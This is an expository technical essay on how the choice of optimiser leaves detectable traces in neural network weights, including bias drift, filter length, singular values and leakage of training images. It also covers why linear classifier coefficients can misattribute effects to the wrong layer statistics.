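### How the drift depends on the remainder and on epsilon

The same calculation for other remainders, again with a learning rate of 0.001 and 10,000 steps of random sign, gives these drifts:

| Remainder $r$ | Momentum SGD | RMSProp | Adam |
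|---|---|---|---|
| 10⁻⁹ | 0.000000002 | 0.00001 | 0.009 |
| 10⁻⁸ | 0.00000002 | 0.0001 | 0.05 |
| 10⁻⁷ | 0.0000002 | 0.001 | 0.09 |
| 10⁻⁶ | 0.000002 | 0.01 | 0.099 |
| 10⁻⁵ | 0.00002 | 0.07 | 0.1 |

Under momentum SGD, the drift is always proportional to $r$. Under Adam, it is nearly constant when $r$ is well above $\epsilon$ and becomes proportional to $r$ only when $r$ is far below $\epsilon$. NVIDIA's *Epsilon ε in Adam optimizer* mentions that an $\epsilon$ of 10⁻¹⁵ has worked better than the default for training large models. With that value, even a remainder of 10⁻¹² would produce the full drift of 0.1. The bias stays at its starting value under all three rules only if the remainder is exactly zero.

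The drift depends as much on the random sign of the rounding errors as on their size. If the errors always had the same sign, the steps would add up instead of partly cancelling, and the drift would be 9.1 under Adam, 0.1 under RMSProp and 0.00002 under momentum SGD.

Ten thousand steps is realistic for the 2020 networks. Their learning rate fell by 4 per cent per epoch, so the random steps in a long training run produce as much drift as 12.8 epochs at the initial rate. With a batch size of 64, that is 11,000 steps on MNIST and 1,000 on STL-10. At the same initial learning rate, Adam's drift would be about 0.10 on MNIST and 0.03 on STL-10. The difference in the number of updates could therefore be visible in the biases too.

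### A hypothesis about the 2020 result

If this drift occurs, the optimiser can be identified from parameters that do not affect the output. The running mean follows the bias during training, so the two cancel almost exactly afterwards. The drift would explain why the optimiser could be identified from convolutional biases in 2020. All biases start at zero, whatever the initialisation scheme, so little else obscures the difference between optimisers. The initial learning rate varied by a factor of 25, which is less than the 91-fold difference between the drifts of Adam and RMSProp at $r = 10^{-7}$.

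But this is a hypothesis. Eilertsen and colleagues did not test why biases reveal the optimiser, and there seems to be no published demonstration of the drift. Two observations also count against a simple version of the hypothesis. The fully connected layers in those networks also have batch normalisation after their biases, so these biases should drift too, yet the largest coefficients were on the convolutional layers' biases. Biases also separated the optimisers in the networks of Unterthiner and colleagues, which had no batch normalisation, so the optimiser must affect biases in at least one other way.

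The size of the remainder might explain the first observation. With 64 images in a batch, the bias gradient is a sum of 65,536 error signals in the first convolutional layer, one for each position in each image, and a sum of 64 in a fully connected layer. If the longer sums leave larger remainders, the convolutional biases belong in the lower rows of the table, where RMSProp clearly differs from momentum SGD. In the upper rows, both are so close to zero compared with Adam that a linear classifier could hardly separate them.

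A test can use networks that are already trained. Among networks with similar learning rates and run lengths, the spread of the convolutional biases should be largest under Adam and almost zero under momentum SGD. The biases should also wander from one snapshot to the next instead of settling.

### Broken zero sums in language models

A study of language models shows that rounding errors of this kind can change the course of training. In these models, an *attention* layer compares a vector called a query with a list of vectors called keys, gives each key a score, and turns the scores into weights that sum to one. Adding the same vector to every key changes all of a query's scores by the same amount, which leaves the weights unchanged. The gradients with respect to each query's scores therefore sum to exactly zero, for much the same reason as the error signals in front of batch normalisation.

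In *Broken Symmetry in BF16 Attention*, Chen, Dong and colleagues (2026) trained a model with 450 million parameters on 50 billion tokens (pieces of text), using a standard program that rounds these gradients to 16 bits. Training looked normal for 25 billion tokens. Then the gradient's length grew a thousandfold, and the loss ended 0.2 above that of an otherwise identical run with 32-bit attention. An error in the forward computation caused most of the growth, and fixing it made training stable. But the query gradients still had a median error of 219 per cent, because the rounded gradients no longer summed to zero and the small excess was multiplied by the average key, which was large by then. Restoring the zero sum reduced the error to 0.34 per cent.

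They give a small example in which four score gradients are 1 + 3/1024, −1, −3/1024 and 0. Rounding turns the first into 1, so the sum becomes −3/1024 instead of 0. Every key has a first coordinate of 65,536 and the scores are scaled by 1/8, so the first coordinate of the query gradient becomes −24 instead of 0.

The stable run also ended up with different parameters. After 33.6 billion tokens, typical attention scores in two of its layers were 40,000 to 50,000, compared with under 10 in the same model with accurate gradients. So when terms that should sum to zero don't, the effect on the trained parameters can be large. This does not confirm the bias hypothesis, because here the size of the keys amplified the error, and the rounding was far coarser than in 32-bit arithmetic.

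In some language models, the bias added to every attention key is a closer counterpart to the cancelled bias. *Role of Bias Terms in Dot-Product Attention* (2023) proves that this bias is redundant, while the query and value biases are not. In experiments on trained models, changing the key bias altered the outputs only by numerical error. Its exact gradient is also zero, so it should drift in the same way under Adam.

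### The length of a filter

The weights must also contain information about the optimiser, since the deep meta-classifiers could do without the biases. Eilertsen and colleagues also mapped the convolutional parameters of 60,000 snapshots in two dimensions, based on the ten directions in which the parameters vary most, and the map shows clear patterns by optimiser. The size of the weights probably contributes to these patterns. Grosse notes in *Adaptive Gradient Methods, Normalization, and Weight Decay* that these three techniques combine in surprising ways, but that elementary arithmetic is mostly enough to understand the result.

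Batch normalisation cancels any positive factor in front of a filter $w$, so $L(\alpha w) = L(w)$ for every $\alpha > 0$. Differentiating with respect to $\alpha$ at $\alpha = 1$ gives

$$w\cdot\nabla L(w) = 0 .$$

The gradient is perpendicular to the filter. By Pythagoras' theorem, a step of plain gradient descent can then only make the filter longer:

$$\|w-\eta\nabla L\|^2 = \|w\|^2 + \eta^2\|\nabla L\|^2 .$$

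If $w = (3, 4)$, the gradient is $(-0.4, 0.3)$ and the learning rate is 1, the new filter is $(3.4, 3.7)$. Its squared length is 25.25, up from 25.

The same symmetry means that doubling a filter's length halves its gradient, because the same change in a weight now turns the filter by half the angle. If $c$ is the length of the gradient for a filter of length 1, the filter's squared length rises by $\eta^2c^2/\|w\|^2$ per step. If $c$ stays constant, the filter's length therefore grows as the fourth root of the number of steps.

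Adam and RMSProp take steps of nearly the same size however small the gradient is. If the steps of a filter with $d$ weights behave like random steps of size $\eta$ per weight, its squared length rises by about $\eta^2d$ per step, and its length grows with the square root of the number of steps. This is only approximate, because dividing each gradient component by its own size means the step is no longer exactly perpendicular to the filter. For the gradient above, Adam's first step is in the direction (1, −1), which makes the filter slightly shorter. Gradients ten times smaller would cut the early growth in squared length to a hundredth under SGD but leave it the same under Adam.

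A first-layer filter in the 2020 networks has 75 weights. With a learning rate of 0.001 and 10,000 steps, Adam adds about 0.75 to its squared length. This lengthens the filter from 0.74 to 1.14 under Glorot initialisation, but only from 8.66 to 8.70 under random normal initialisation. In a collection that mixes both schemes, the spread caused by the initialisation hides Adam's effect in the filter statistics, but not in the biases.

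*Neural Mechanics* (2023) derives equations for such combinations of parameters and confirms them on VGG-16, a larger image classifier, with and without batch normalisation. The squared lengths of VGG-16's filters follow simpler curves than its individual weights do. The sum of these squared lengths in a layer can be calculated from the mean $\mu$ and variance $\sigma^2$ of the layer's weights, since the average squared weight is $\sigma^2+\mu^2$.

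### Starting size and the choice of optimiser

Filter length also affects how well an optimiser works. A random normal filter in the first layer starts about 11.7 times as long as a Glorot filter. Its gradient is therefore 11.7 times smaller, and since the filter is also 11.7 times as long, an SGD step turns it by an angle 137 times smaller. Adam's step is the same size for both filters, so the angle is only 11.7 times smaller.

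This fits the 2020 supplement, where momentum SGD produced networks almost as accurate as those trained with Adam and RMSProp under Glorot initialisation, but much less accurate ones under constant and random normal initialisation. Eilertsen and colleagues suspect that a momentum of 0.95 is too high early in training, and suggest that a lower value might reverse the pattern. The scale argument could also explain the result for random normal initialisation, but not for constant initialisation.

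The pattern may also have affected the meta-classifier. If momentum runs with random normal weights failed more often, removing failed runs left a larger share of momentum networks with Glorot weights. A statistic of filter size could then help to identify momentum only because it depends on the initialisation.

### Weight decay

Many training programs also shrink every weight by a small proportion at each step, replacing $w$ by $(1-\eta\lambda)w$. This *weight decay* opposes the growth, and the filter approaches the length at which the two balance. In the table, $w_0$ is the initial filter and $t$ the number of steps:

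| Optimiser | Length without weight decay | Length in balance with weight decay |
|---|---|---|
| Plain gradient descent | $\lVert w\rVert^4 \approx \lVert w_0\rVert^4 + 2\eta^2c^2t$ | $\lVert w\rVert^4 \approx \eta c^2/(2\lambda)$ |
| Adam (approximate) | $\lVert w\rVert^2 \approx \lVert w_0\rVert^2 + \eta^2 d\,t$ | $\lVert w\rVert^2 \approx \eta d/(2\lambda)$ |

The balance does not depend on a filter's initial length. With $\eta = 0.001$, $\lambda = 0.01$ and 75 weights, Adam takes every filter towards a length of 1.94, whether it started at 0.74 or 8.66. This takes on the order of 50,000 steps. After a long run with weight decay, filter size should therefore reflect the optimiser, the learning rate and $\lambda$, but no longer the initialisation. The 2020 networks had no weight decay, which is partly why their initialisation remained so easy to recognise.

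The length has no direct effect on the output, but it affects how fast a network learns, because a long filter changes direction more slowly. Li, Chen and Yang (2020) report in *Understanding the Disharmony between Weight Normalization Family and Weight Decay* that networks with normalised weights underfit severely without weight decay, meaning that they fit even their training data poorly.

Whether the bias drift survives weight decay depends on the form of decay. AdamW, the variant of Adam common in language models, shrinks the parameters separately from the gradient step. With $\lambda = 0.01$, this would reduce the drift after 10,000 steps only from 0.091 to 0.087. An older form adds $\lambda b$ to the gradient before Adam rescales it. With $\lambda = 0.0001$, a bias of 0.001 adds 10⁻⁷, as much as the rounding remainder, and a larger bias adds more. Adam would then push the bias back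 towards zero with nearly full steps, and the drift would mostly disappear.

### Muon and the singular values of a matrix

The optimisers of 2020 treat each parameter separately. Muon, a newer optimiser that several developers now use for frontier language models, treats a weight matrix as a whole. A matrix $W$ stretches its inputs by different factors in different directions, and these factors are its *singular values* $\sigma_1 \ge \sigma_2 \ge \dots$ Muon averages the gradients into a matrix $M$, as momentum does. If $M = U\Sigma V^{\top}$, with the singular values of $M$ on the diagonal of $\Sigma$, Muon steps along $UV^{\top}$, so all singular values of the step are about equal.

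Take the averaged gradient

$$M = \begin{pmatrix}1 & 0.9\\ 0.9 & 1\end{pmatrix},$$

which has the singular values 1.9 and 0.1. SGD moves the weights 19 times as far in one direction as in the other. Adam, which roughly keeps only the signs, steps along a matrix of four ones, with the singular values 2 and 0. Muon steps along the identity matrix, whose singular values are 1 and 1. So the direction that is weak in the gradient gets a full share under Muon and nothing at all under Adam.

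Liu, Wang and Zhang (2026), in *Optimizer-Model Consistency*, trained GPT-2, a small language model by current standards, with both AdamW and Muon and compared the resulting matrices by their *stable rank*,

$$\frac{\sum_i \sigma_i^2}{\sigma_1^2} .$$

Stable rank is 1 if a matrix stretches only one direction, and equals the number of directions if it stretches all of them equally. Averaged over all linear layers, it was 65.75 with AdamW and 114.72 with Muon. The smaller matrices in this model are 768 by 768, and a matrix of independent random numbers of that size has a stable rank of about 192. The researchers attribute Muon's higher figure to its steps, which have almost full rank and accumulate into the final weights. The published figures are averages, so they do not show which layers differ most.

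The eight layer statistics of 2020 would largely miss this footprint. The variance and mean determine $\sum_i\sigma_i^2$, but $\sigma_1$ depends on how the weights are arranged. For example, the matrices

$$\begin{pmatrix}1&0\\0&1\end{pmatrix} \quad\text{and}\quad \begin{pmatrix}1&1\\0&0\end{pmatrix}$$

contain the same four numbers, so all eight statistics agree, but their stable ranks are 2 and 1. A researcher who wants to recognise Muon from layer statistics should add singular values to the list. They do not depend on the order of the units either.

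This difference comes with differences in behaviour, unlike the drift of a cancelled bias. Liu and colleagues found that the activations inside the AdamW model were sparser, with more values close to zero. They then trained both models further on mathematics, instruction following and programming. In each case, keeping the original optimiser gave the best trade-off between learning the new task and forgetting the old one. In their theory, this happens because the shape of the loss around the trained weights depends on the optimiser that produced them.

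### Recovering training images from the weights

The optimiser also affects how much of the training data can be recovered from a network's weights. In *Which Optimizer Leaks Most?*, Habani, Refael and Lindenbaum (2026) tried to reconstruct training images using only a network's final parameters and architecture. Their networks were fully connected, had no batch normalisation and were trained on at most 1,000 images.

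The attack builds on a theorem about networks that continue training long after they classify every training image correctly. Under gradient descent, their weights approach, up to an overall factor, a state in which

$$\theta = \sum_i \lambda_i\,y_i\,\nabla_\theta f(x_i;\theta), \qquad \lambda_i \ge 0,$$

where $x_i$ are the training images, $y_i = \pm1$ their labels and $f$ the network's output. Like the sum of patches that makes up a filter, this ties the weights directly to the images. An attacker who knows $\theta$ can search for images and factors $\lambda_i$ that satisfy the equation. Only images close to the decision boundary have a factor above zero, and these were the only ones that the researchers could recover.

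The left-hand side is different for Muon and Adam. Gradient descent favours solutions in which the sum of squared weights is small, Muon those in which each matrix's largest singular value is small, and Adam those in which the largest absolute weight is small. Under Adam, the sum on the right only has to match the signs of the weights with the largest absolute value and be zero at all other weights. Habani and colleagues count the independent numbers that the left-hand side takes from the weights. For a network with 3,072 inputs, two layers of 1,000 units and one output, their formulas give 4,073,999 for SGD, 7,068 for Muon (if no matrix has a repeated largest singular value) and none for Adam.

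They measured success by the average structural similarity score of the 30 best reconstructions, where identical images score 1. They considered an image recognisable if it scored above 0.4.

| Training images | SGD | Adam | Muon |
|---|---|---|---|
| 500 from MNIST, odd or even digits | 0.346 | 0.249 | 0.431 |
| 500 from CIFAR-10, vehicles or animals | 0.229 | 0.138 | 0.551 |
| 500 from CIFAR-10, ten classes | 0.383 | 0.207 | 0.534 |
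| 100 from CIFAR-10, vehicles or animals, longer training | 0.623 | 0.149 | 0.698 |
| 1,000 from CIFAR-10, vehicles or animals, longer training | 0.300 | 0.120 | 0.419 |

In the last two rows, all networks trained until the loss was below 10⁻⁸, and the attack also penalised impossible pixel values.

Adam's low scores are consistent across datasets, sample sizes and architectures. They show resistance to this family of attacks, but Habani and colleagues stress that they do not formally guarantee privacy. Muon's lead over SGD is less general. SGD needed a million steps to reach a loss that Muon and Adam reached in 10,000, and with 100 images and longer training its score came close to Muon's. In a network with layers of 1,000, 500 and 100 units, the two scores were practically equal, at 0.417 and 0.423. In the Muon networks, Muon trained only the matrices between hidden layers, while SGD trained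 the first layer, which multiplies the pixels. The comparison therefore does not show which layer the additional information comes from.

This result makes the dataset coefficients harder to interpret. If the optimiser determines how training images affect the weights, a statistic that identifies the dataset among SGD networks may be much less useful among Adam networks. The 2020 dataset classifier learned from networks trained with all three optimisers, so its coefficients are a compromise between them. Fitting a separate classifier for each optimiser would show whether the first layer's filters stand out every time.

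## When a large coefficient marks the wrong layer statistic

Fitting a separate classifier for each optimiser would remove one source of confusion, but each classifier could still give a large coefficient to a statistic that the setting never changed, or a small one to a statistic that it changed a lot. This can happen because coefficients depend on how the statistics vary together, and the statistics of one network share many causes, such as its initialisation, learning rate and run length. In either case, the third premise in the argument from coefficient to layer, that large coefficients mark the statistics that changed, would be false.

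### A statistic that only cancels noise

Suppose a first-layer statistic, $A = s + d$, depends on both the optimiser and run length. The optimiser signal $s$ is 1 for Adam and −1 for momentum. The run-length effect $d$ is 2 for a long run and −2 for a short one, and long runs are equally common with both optimisers. A fifth-layer statistic, $B = d$, depends only on run length.

| Network | A | B | A − B |
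|---|---|---|---|
| Adam, long run | 3 | 2 | 1 |
| Adam, short run | −1 | −2 | 1 |
| Momentum, long run | 1 | 2 | −1 |
| Momentum, short run | −3 | −2 | −1 |

B takes the same values under both optimisers, so guessing from B alone is no better than tossing a coin. A alone identifies at most three of the four kinds of network, with a cut-off between 1 and 3. The difference A − B identifies all four, because the subtraction removes the run length. With a large $C$, a support vector machine finds exactly this difference, and its coefficients are (1, −1). Least squares gives the same answer. The signal has variance 1 and the run-length effect has variance 4, so the covariance matrix of the two statistics and the least-squares coefficients are

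$$\Sigma = \begin{pmatrix}5 & 4\\ 4 & 4\end{pmatrix}, \qquad w = \Sigma^{-1}\begin{pmatrix}1\\0\end{pmatrix} = \begin{pmatrix}1\\-1\end{pmatrix},$$

where (1, 0) lists the covariances of A and B with the optimiser.

Ranking by coefficient size ranks the two layers equally, although the optimiser affected only one of them. B is a *suppressor*, a feature that carries no information about the class but gets a large coefficient because it cancels noise in another feature. Standardising hardly helps, since it changes the coefficients to 2.24 and −2.

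Suppose instead that the optimiser had affected the fifth layer, so that $A = d$ and $B = s + d$. The coefficients would then be (−1, 1). Because the coefficient norm ignores signs, it is the same in both cases in raw units and doesn't show which layer the optimiser changed.

In *Learning How to Explain Neural Networks*, Kindermans, Schütt and colleagues (2017) analyse the same two-dimensional case and explain why this happens. The coefficient vector removes the noise completely only if it is perpendicular to the direction in which the noise moves the data, here (1, 1). The noise therefore largely determines the vector's direction, and the signal mainly affects its sign and length.

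Real suppressors have noise of their own. If B also contains independent noise with variance $v$, its least-squares coefficient is $4/(4+v)$ times the size of A's, which is half for $v = 4$ and a fifth for $v = 16$. A strong suppressor must therefore share most of its variation with the statistic it corrects, which is rare for unrelated measurements but often true of statistics from the same training run.

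### Copies that share a coefficient

A layer that the setting did change can also get a small or zero coefficient. Suppose five statistics are identical, and all equal 1 for Adam and −1 for momentum. Any five coefficients that add up to 1 give the right scores. The squared penalty is smallest when each is 0.2, so every copy looks a fifth as important as it would alone. A penalty on absolute values is the same however the total is divided into non-negative parts, so the fitting program may give one copy a coefficient of 1 and the rest 0. Kriegeskorte and Douglas show this with two brain-scan measurements that contain the same signal, where the absolute-value penalty may pick one arbitrarily.

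The sharing distorts comparisons between layers. Let $P = s + e_1$ come from one layer and $Q = s + e_2$ from another, with independent noise of variance 1 in each. They are equally informative, and least squares gives each a coefficient of 1/3. If the first layer supplies five copies of $P$ and the fit includes a very small squared penalty, the coefficient on each copy is 0.067, while the coefficient on $Q$ is still 0.33. Summing the squared coefficients within each layer doesn't correct this, since the totals are 0.022 for the first layer and 0.111 for the second.

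Layer statistics contain many such near-copies. If the biases of a layer follow a normal distribution around zero with standard deviation $\sigma$, their 1st, 25th, 75th and 99th percentiles are $-2.33\sigma$, $-0.67\sigma$, $0.67\sigma$ and $2.33\sigma$, and their variance is $\sigma^2$. The same formulas give these five statistics for the neighbour differences, with $\sqrt2\,\sigma$ in place of $\sigma$. So ten of the sixteen features depend only on $\sigma$. An optimiser that doubles $\sigma$ changes all ten, and the classifier can divide its weight among them in many ways.

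Accuracy does not reveal this. *Visual features as stepping stones toward semantics*, a study that fitted weighted models to brain responses to 96 images, notes that correlated predictors make a model's weights less stable without harming its performance. When predictors are correlated, a small coefficient is also weaker evidence than a large one. The 2020 optimiser classifier gave small coefficients to the biases of the fully connected layers, which seemed to count against the idea that these biases drift under Adam. But they may have drifted along with the convolutional biases and so given the classifier little new information.

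### From coefficients to patterns

Haufe, Meinecke and colleagues (2014), in *On the interpretation of weight vectors of linear models in multivariate neuroimaging*, proposed a correction. A classifier computes a score from the features, $\hat y = w\cdot x$, which they call a backward model. They replace it with a forward model, which describes how the features vary with the score:

$$x = a\,\hat y + \varepsilon .$$

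Here $x$ and $\hat y$ are measured from their averages, and $\varepsilon$ is the part of the features that is uncorrelated with the score. Taking the covariance of both sides with $\hat y$ removes $\varepsilon$ and leaves $\mathrm{Cov}(x,\hat y) = a\,\mathrm{Var}(\hat y)$. Since $\hat y = w\cdot x$, the left side equals $\Sigma w$, so

$$a = \frac{\Sigma w}{\mathrm{Var}(\hat y)} .$$

The *activation pattern* $a$ is, up to scale, the feature covariance multiplied by the coefficients. In the example, $\Sigma w = (5-4,\ 4-4) = (1, 0)$, so A has a pattern value of 1 and B has 0. Subtracting $a\,\hat y$ from the data leaves $(d, d)$, the effect of run length.

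*Minimizing False-Positive Attributions in Explanations of Non-Linear Models* (2025) gives the formula for several outputs, $A = \Sigma_X W \Sigma_S^{-1}$, where $W$ has one column of coefficients per output and $\Sigma_S$ is the covariance matrix of the outputs. The inverse exists only if no output is a weighted sum of the others. One-versus-rest machines can violate this condition. In the earlier example with three optimisers, the three coefficient vectors add up to zero, so two of the scores determine the third. A researcher can instead compute a separate pattern for each machine, which requires only the covariance of each statistic with that machine's score. That is 480 numbers per machine, rather than the 115,440 distinct variances and covariances in $\Sigma_X$.

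The algebra always produces a pattern, but the pattern can be read as the effect of the optimiser only if the score follows the optimiser closely, the other influences on the statistics are uncorrelated with the optimiser, and the relation is linear. *Decoding dynamic brain patterns from evoked responses* (2016), a tutorial on brain recordings, advises caution when the classifier performs poorly, which would apply to batch size in the 2020 study. *Generalizing, Decoding, and Optimizing Support Vector Machine Classification* (2018) objects that the method assumes zero averages for data, signal and noise, which often fails in practice. Subtracting the averages largely solves this problem within one fixed collection.

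### The true setting in place of the score

*A Lightweight Generative Model for Interpretable Subject-level Prediction* (2023) points out a more basic limitation, which is that the pattern depends on the coefficients only through the classifier's predictions. The formula is an ordinary regression of each feature on the predicted class instead of the true one. The better the predictions, the closer the pattern comes to a plain comparison of class averages. For linear discriminant analysis without a penalty, where $w = \Sigma^{-1}(\mu_+-\mu_-)$ and $\mu_\pm$ are the class averages, the pattern is exactly $\mu_+-\mu_-$, and the influence of suppressors disappears.

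With a penalty it need not disappear. If $C$ is below 1/12 in the example with four networks, all of them fall short of the margin, and the coefficients are $(4C, 0)$. The table compares two values of $C$:

| Fit | Coefficients of A and B | Pattern $\Sigma w$ | Covariance with the true optimiser |
|---|---|---|---|
| Large $C$ | 1, −1 | 1, 0 | 1, 0 |
| $C = 0.05$ | 0.2, 0 | 1, 0.8 | 1, 0 |

With the strong penalty, the coefficients identify the right statistic, but the transformation reintroduces the error because the score depends on A alone and B varies with A, since both contain the run length. So neither coefficients nor patterns are reliable unless we know how strongly the penalty acted, and the 2020 paper doesn't report $C$. The covariance with the true optimiser is right in both rows.

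Whoever trains the networks knows the true settings, so they can always compare a layer statistic directly between settings. This comparison also supports causal claims better than classifier weights do. *Causal interpretation rules for encoding and decoding models in neuroimaging* (2015) shows that when the experimenter controls the stimulus, a model that predicts brain activity from the stimulus allows unambiguous causal statements, whereas a linear decoder can give a large weight to a feature that doesn't pick up the signal. Choosing the optimiser at random corresponds to controlling the stimulus. If a statistic differs between Adam and momentum networks by more than chance, the optimiser caused the difference, apart from any part due to the imbalance created by discarding failed runs.

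Some problems remain even with true labels. Suppose Adam runs tend to last longer, so that $s$ and $d$ have a covariance of 0.5. The covariances with the optimiser become 1.5 for A and 0.5 for B. The fifth layer then does differ between optimisers, but only because of the longer runs. This could easily happen in the 2020 collection, because its stopping rules depend on how accuracy develops. A change that begins in one layer and alters the next layer's inputs will also show up in the statistics of both.

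Patterns also fail to rank statistics by reliability. If $A = s$ exactly and $B = s$ plus noise of variance 9, the classifier uses only A, but both statistics have a pattern value of 1. *Generalizing, Decoding, and Optimizing Support Vector Machine Classification* also objects that the covariance blurs the most discriminating feature over all the others. Dividing each pattern value by its statistic's standard deviation gives correlations of 1 for A and 0.32 for B, which ranks A above B.

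### Coefficients and patterns inside neural networks

Each unit of a neural network also computes a weighted sum, so the same question arises about its weights. Kindermans and colleagues tested it on VGG-16 with ImageNet photographs. For every unit, they estimated the part of the input that carries the unit's output, subtracted it, and measured how well the remainder predicted the output. Subtracting along the unit's weights removed some of the information in the first layer, but in higher layers it worked little better than subtracting along a random direction. Subtracting along patterns estimated from data removed much more. This suggests that cancelling noise largely determines the weights of a real network, but it does not show the same for a classifier of layer statistics.

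In *Shaping & Monitoring Models through their Internal Representations* (2026), Fel, Kowal and colleagues extend the distinction to *concepts*, properties of an input such as whether a photograph has water in the background. A linear probe finds the direction along which the concept is easiest to read. The difference between average activations with and without the concept gives the direction the activations move when the concept changes. The two directions match only if the activations vary equally in all directions.

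They also show that these directions belong to one family. For a direction $v$ of length 1, let $R^2(v)$ be the squared correlation with the class and $V(v)$ the variance of the data along $v$. The family consists of the directions that maximise

$$R^2(v)\,V(v)^{\gamma} .$$

With $\gamma = 0$ the winner is the least-squares probe, with $\gamma = 1$ the difference of class averages, and with a very large $\gamma$ the direction of greatest variance. For statistics A and B the three directions are:

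| $\gamma$ | Direction (A, B) | $R^2$ | Variance | $R^2$ × variance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.71, −0.71 | 1.00 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 1 | 1, 0 | 0.20 | 5.00 | 1.00 |
| very large | 0.75, 0.66 | 0.07 | 8.53 | 0.56 |

The probe predicts perfectly along a direction in which the networks hardly vary, while the direction of greatest variance mostly reflects run length. Fel and colleagues penalised an image classifier for relying on the background, and their results improved steadily as they moved from the probe towards the difference of averages.

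They also prove that deleting the probe's direction from the data can leave linear information about the class, while deleting the pattern's direction removes it. In the example, deleting the probe's direction, (1, −1), leaves every network with $s/2 + d$ in both statistics, which still correlates with the optimiser. Deleting the pattern's direction, A, leaves only the run length.

### In defence of the coefficients

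The coefficients still correctly describe what the classifier computes. The classifier in the example uses B, and removing B lowers its accuracy from 100 per cent to at most 75 per cent. An engineer who wants a meta-classifier with fewer inputs should therefore keep B. Someone who wants to know how the score would respond to a changed statistic needs the coefficients rather than the pattern.

In another experiment that supports this, Kindermans and colleagues ranked the patches of an image by their supposed contribution to a network's decision, blanked them out in that order, and recorded how quickly the network's confidence fell. Rankings based on linear patterns were better than a random order but worse than rankings based on the weights. The best rankings came from a method that estimates separate patterns for positive and negative outputs. A good description of how the data vary with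 the class can thus be a poor guide to what a network's decision depends on.

So the right choice depends on the purpose. Haufe and colleagues give the example of a surgeon who must know where a brain function originates before deciding where to remove tissue. Attributing a training effect to a layer resembles the surgeon's problem. Eilertsen and colleagues claim that most differences between optimisers are in the convolutional biases. That claim is about the networks rather than the classifier, so the classifier's coefficients alone cannot support it.

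### The failed logistic regression

It is odd that logistic regression did no better than chance on the 2020 features, because the method is so similar to a linear support vector machine. Both compute a weighted sum and differ mainly in how they penalise errors. If $m$ is the score multiplied by the correct label (1 or −1), the penalties are

$$\log(1+e^{-m}) \quad\text{and}\quad \max(0,\ 1-m).$$

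At margins $m = -2$, 0 and 2, the logistic regression loss is 2.13, 0.69 and 0.13, and the support vector machine's hinge loss is 3, 1 and 0. Such a small difference between the losses can hardly explain why one classifier has good accuracy and the other performs at chance.

Eilertsen and colleagues mention the failure only once in the 2020 paper, when they introduce the 16 statistics and before they describe the layer-by-layer version, so they may have tried logistic regression only on the 16 whole-network features. Even with only those features, it should have predicted the initialisation scheme better than chance, because variance is one of them. One scheme draws weights with a variance of 1, while the Glorot schemes give most weights in these networks a variance of less than 0.01. The fitting itself therefore probably went wrong.

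Features on very different scales are a plausible reason for the failure of logistic regression. A unit in the first fully connected layer has 512 inputs, so its running variance is around a hundred under random normal initialisation and below one under the Glorot schemes. The percentiles of the biases may differ between networks by only a few hundredths. With plain gradient descent, the number of steps needed grows with the square of the ratio between the largest and smallest standard deviations. If these are 50 and 0.02, logistic regression needs millions of steps to learn the small feature's coefficient. If the program stops earlier, the coefficients for the small features are nearly useless. Many support vector machine programs work differently and can succeed on the same data. A programming error or an unsuitable penalty would also explain the failure.

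The failure makes it more likely that the features were unscaled, which would affect the ranking. It does not cast doubt on the accuracy of the support vector machines, which Eilertsen and colleagues measured on 880 separate networks.

### An audit of the 2020 ranking

The clearest case is the dataset classifier, whose largest norms were for the 1st and 99th percentiles of the neighbour differences in the first layer. When features are near-copies that differ only in scale, the squared penalty gives each a coefficient proportional to its scale. For a normal distribution, the 99th percentile is 3.45 times the 75th, so with unscaled features its coefficient would be 3.45 times as large, although both contain the same information. The outer percentiles may therefore have the largest norms because of their scale. They may also be more informative, because strong edges in a filter produce a few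 very large differences, which affect the outer percentiles more than the quartiles. Only the second effect would remain after standardising the features.

Units could also inflate the coefficients of the convolutional biases in the optimiser classifier. A bias percentile with a half-gap of 0.05 between the classes needs a coefficient of 20 if the classifier can't use another statistic in its place, while a running mean with a half-gap of 0.5 needs only 2.

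The error bars in the published plots show the standard deviation over ten training runs, but the paper doesn't say what changed from run to run. If each run used the same networks, the bars show only how repeatable the fitting is. Even if each run used new networks, small error bars would not rule out suppressors, because B in the example would get a coefficient close to −1 in every new collection.

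Other evidence supports some of the rankings more strongly than the coefficients do. The local deep classifiers also recognised the dataset more easily from convolutional layers, and the training rule explains how images affect first-layer filters. For the activation function, a direct calculation predicts different running means. The claim about the optimiser has weaker support. The convolutional biases quite likely differ between optimisers, because all biases start at zero and Unterthiner and colleagues also saw biases separate groups of networks by optimiser. But no comparable evidence supports the claim that these biases contain *most* of the differences.

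### Checks that would separate the explanations

The released networks are enough to run five inexpensive checks. The table shows their results for the suppressor example and for the five identical copies:

| Check | Statistics A and B | Five copies |
|---|---|---|
| Coefficients after standardising | 2.24 and −2 | 0.2 each |
| Covariance with the true optimiser | 1 and 0 | 1 each |
| Best accuracy with one statistic | 75% and 50% | 100% each |
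| Accuracy after shuffling one statistic | 50% (A), 75% (B) | 100% |
| Accuracy after shuffling a layer's statistics together | 50% (A's layer), 75% (B's layer) | 50% |

Standardising removes the effect of units and should come first, but it doesn't reveal either error. The covariance and the single-statistic test both show that B is unrelated to the optimiser and that each of the copies is related to it.

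Shuffling gives each network another network's value of a statistic while leaving the fitted classifier unchanged. The resulting loss of accuracy measures how much the classifier uses that statistic, so B still looks important. Shuffling one of five copies of a statistic has no effect, because the other four still contain the information. A researcher should therefore shuffle all sixteen features of one parameter kind in one layer together, which gives 30 groups instead of 480 features.

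If each statistic is tested separately, about 24 of 480 unaffected statistics would appear significant at the usual 5 per cent level. Dividing the level by 480 corrects for this, but with 1,758 networks a correlation of about 0.09 still passes. Many statistics may therefore pass, which makes the size of the difference more informative than its significance. The comparison should also be made within each initialisation scheme, since removing failed runs may have left Glorot initialisation more common among momentum networks than among the others.

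It also helps to refit the classifier on resampled networks and check whether the results hold. Brain-imaging studies already combine several of these steps. Giubergia, Mascheretti and colleagues (2026), in *An Examination of Task‐Evoked fMRI Data Processing in Functional Connectivity*, used connections between brain regions to distinguish young people with dyslexia from typical readers. In each of six overlapping subsets of the data, they tested every connection individually and passed only the significant ones to a linear support vector machine. They called a connection stable if it was selected in at least five subsets, and interpreted the coefficients using the method of Haufe and colleagues. Testing features individually first also keeps out most pure suppressors, but lowers accuracy somewhat.

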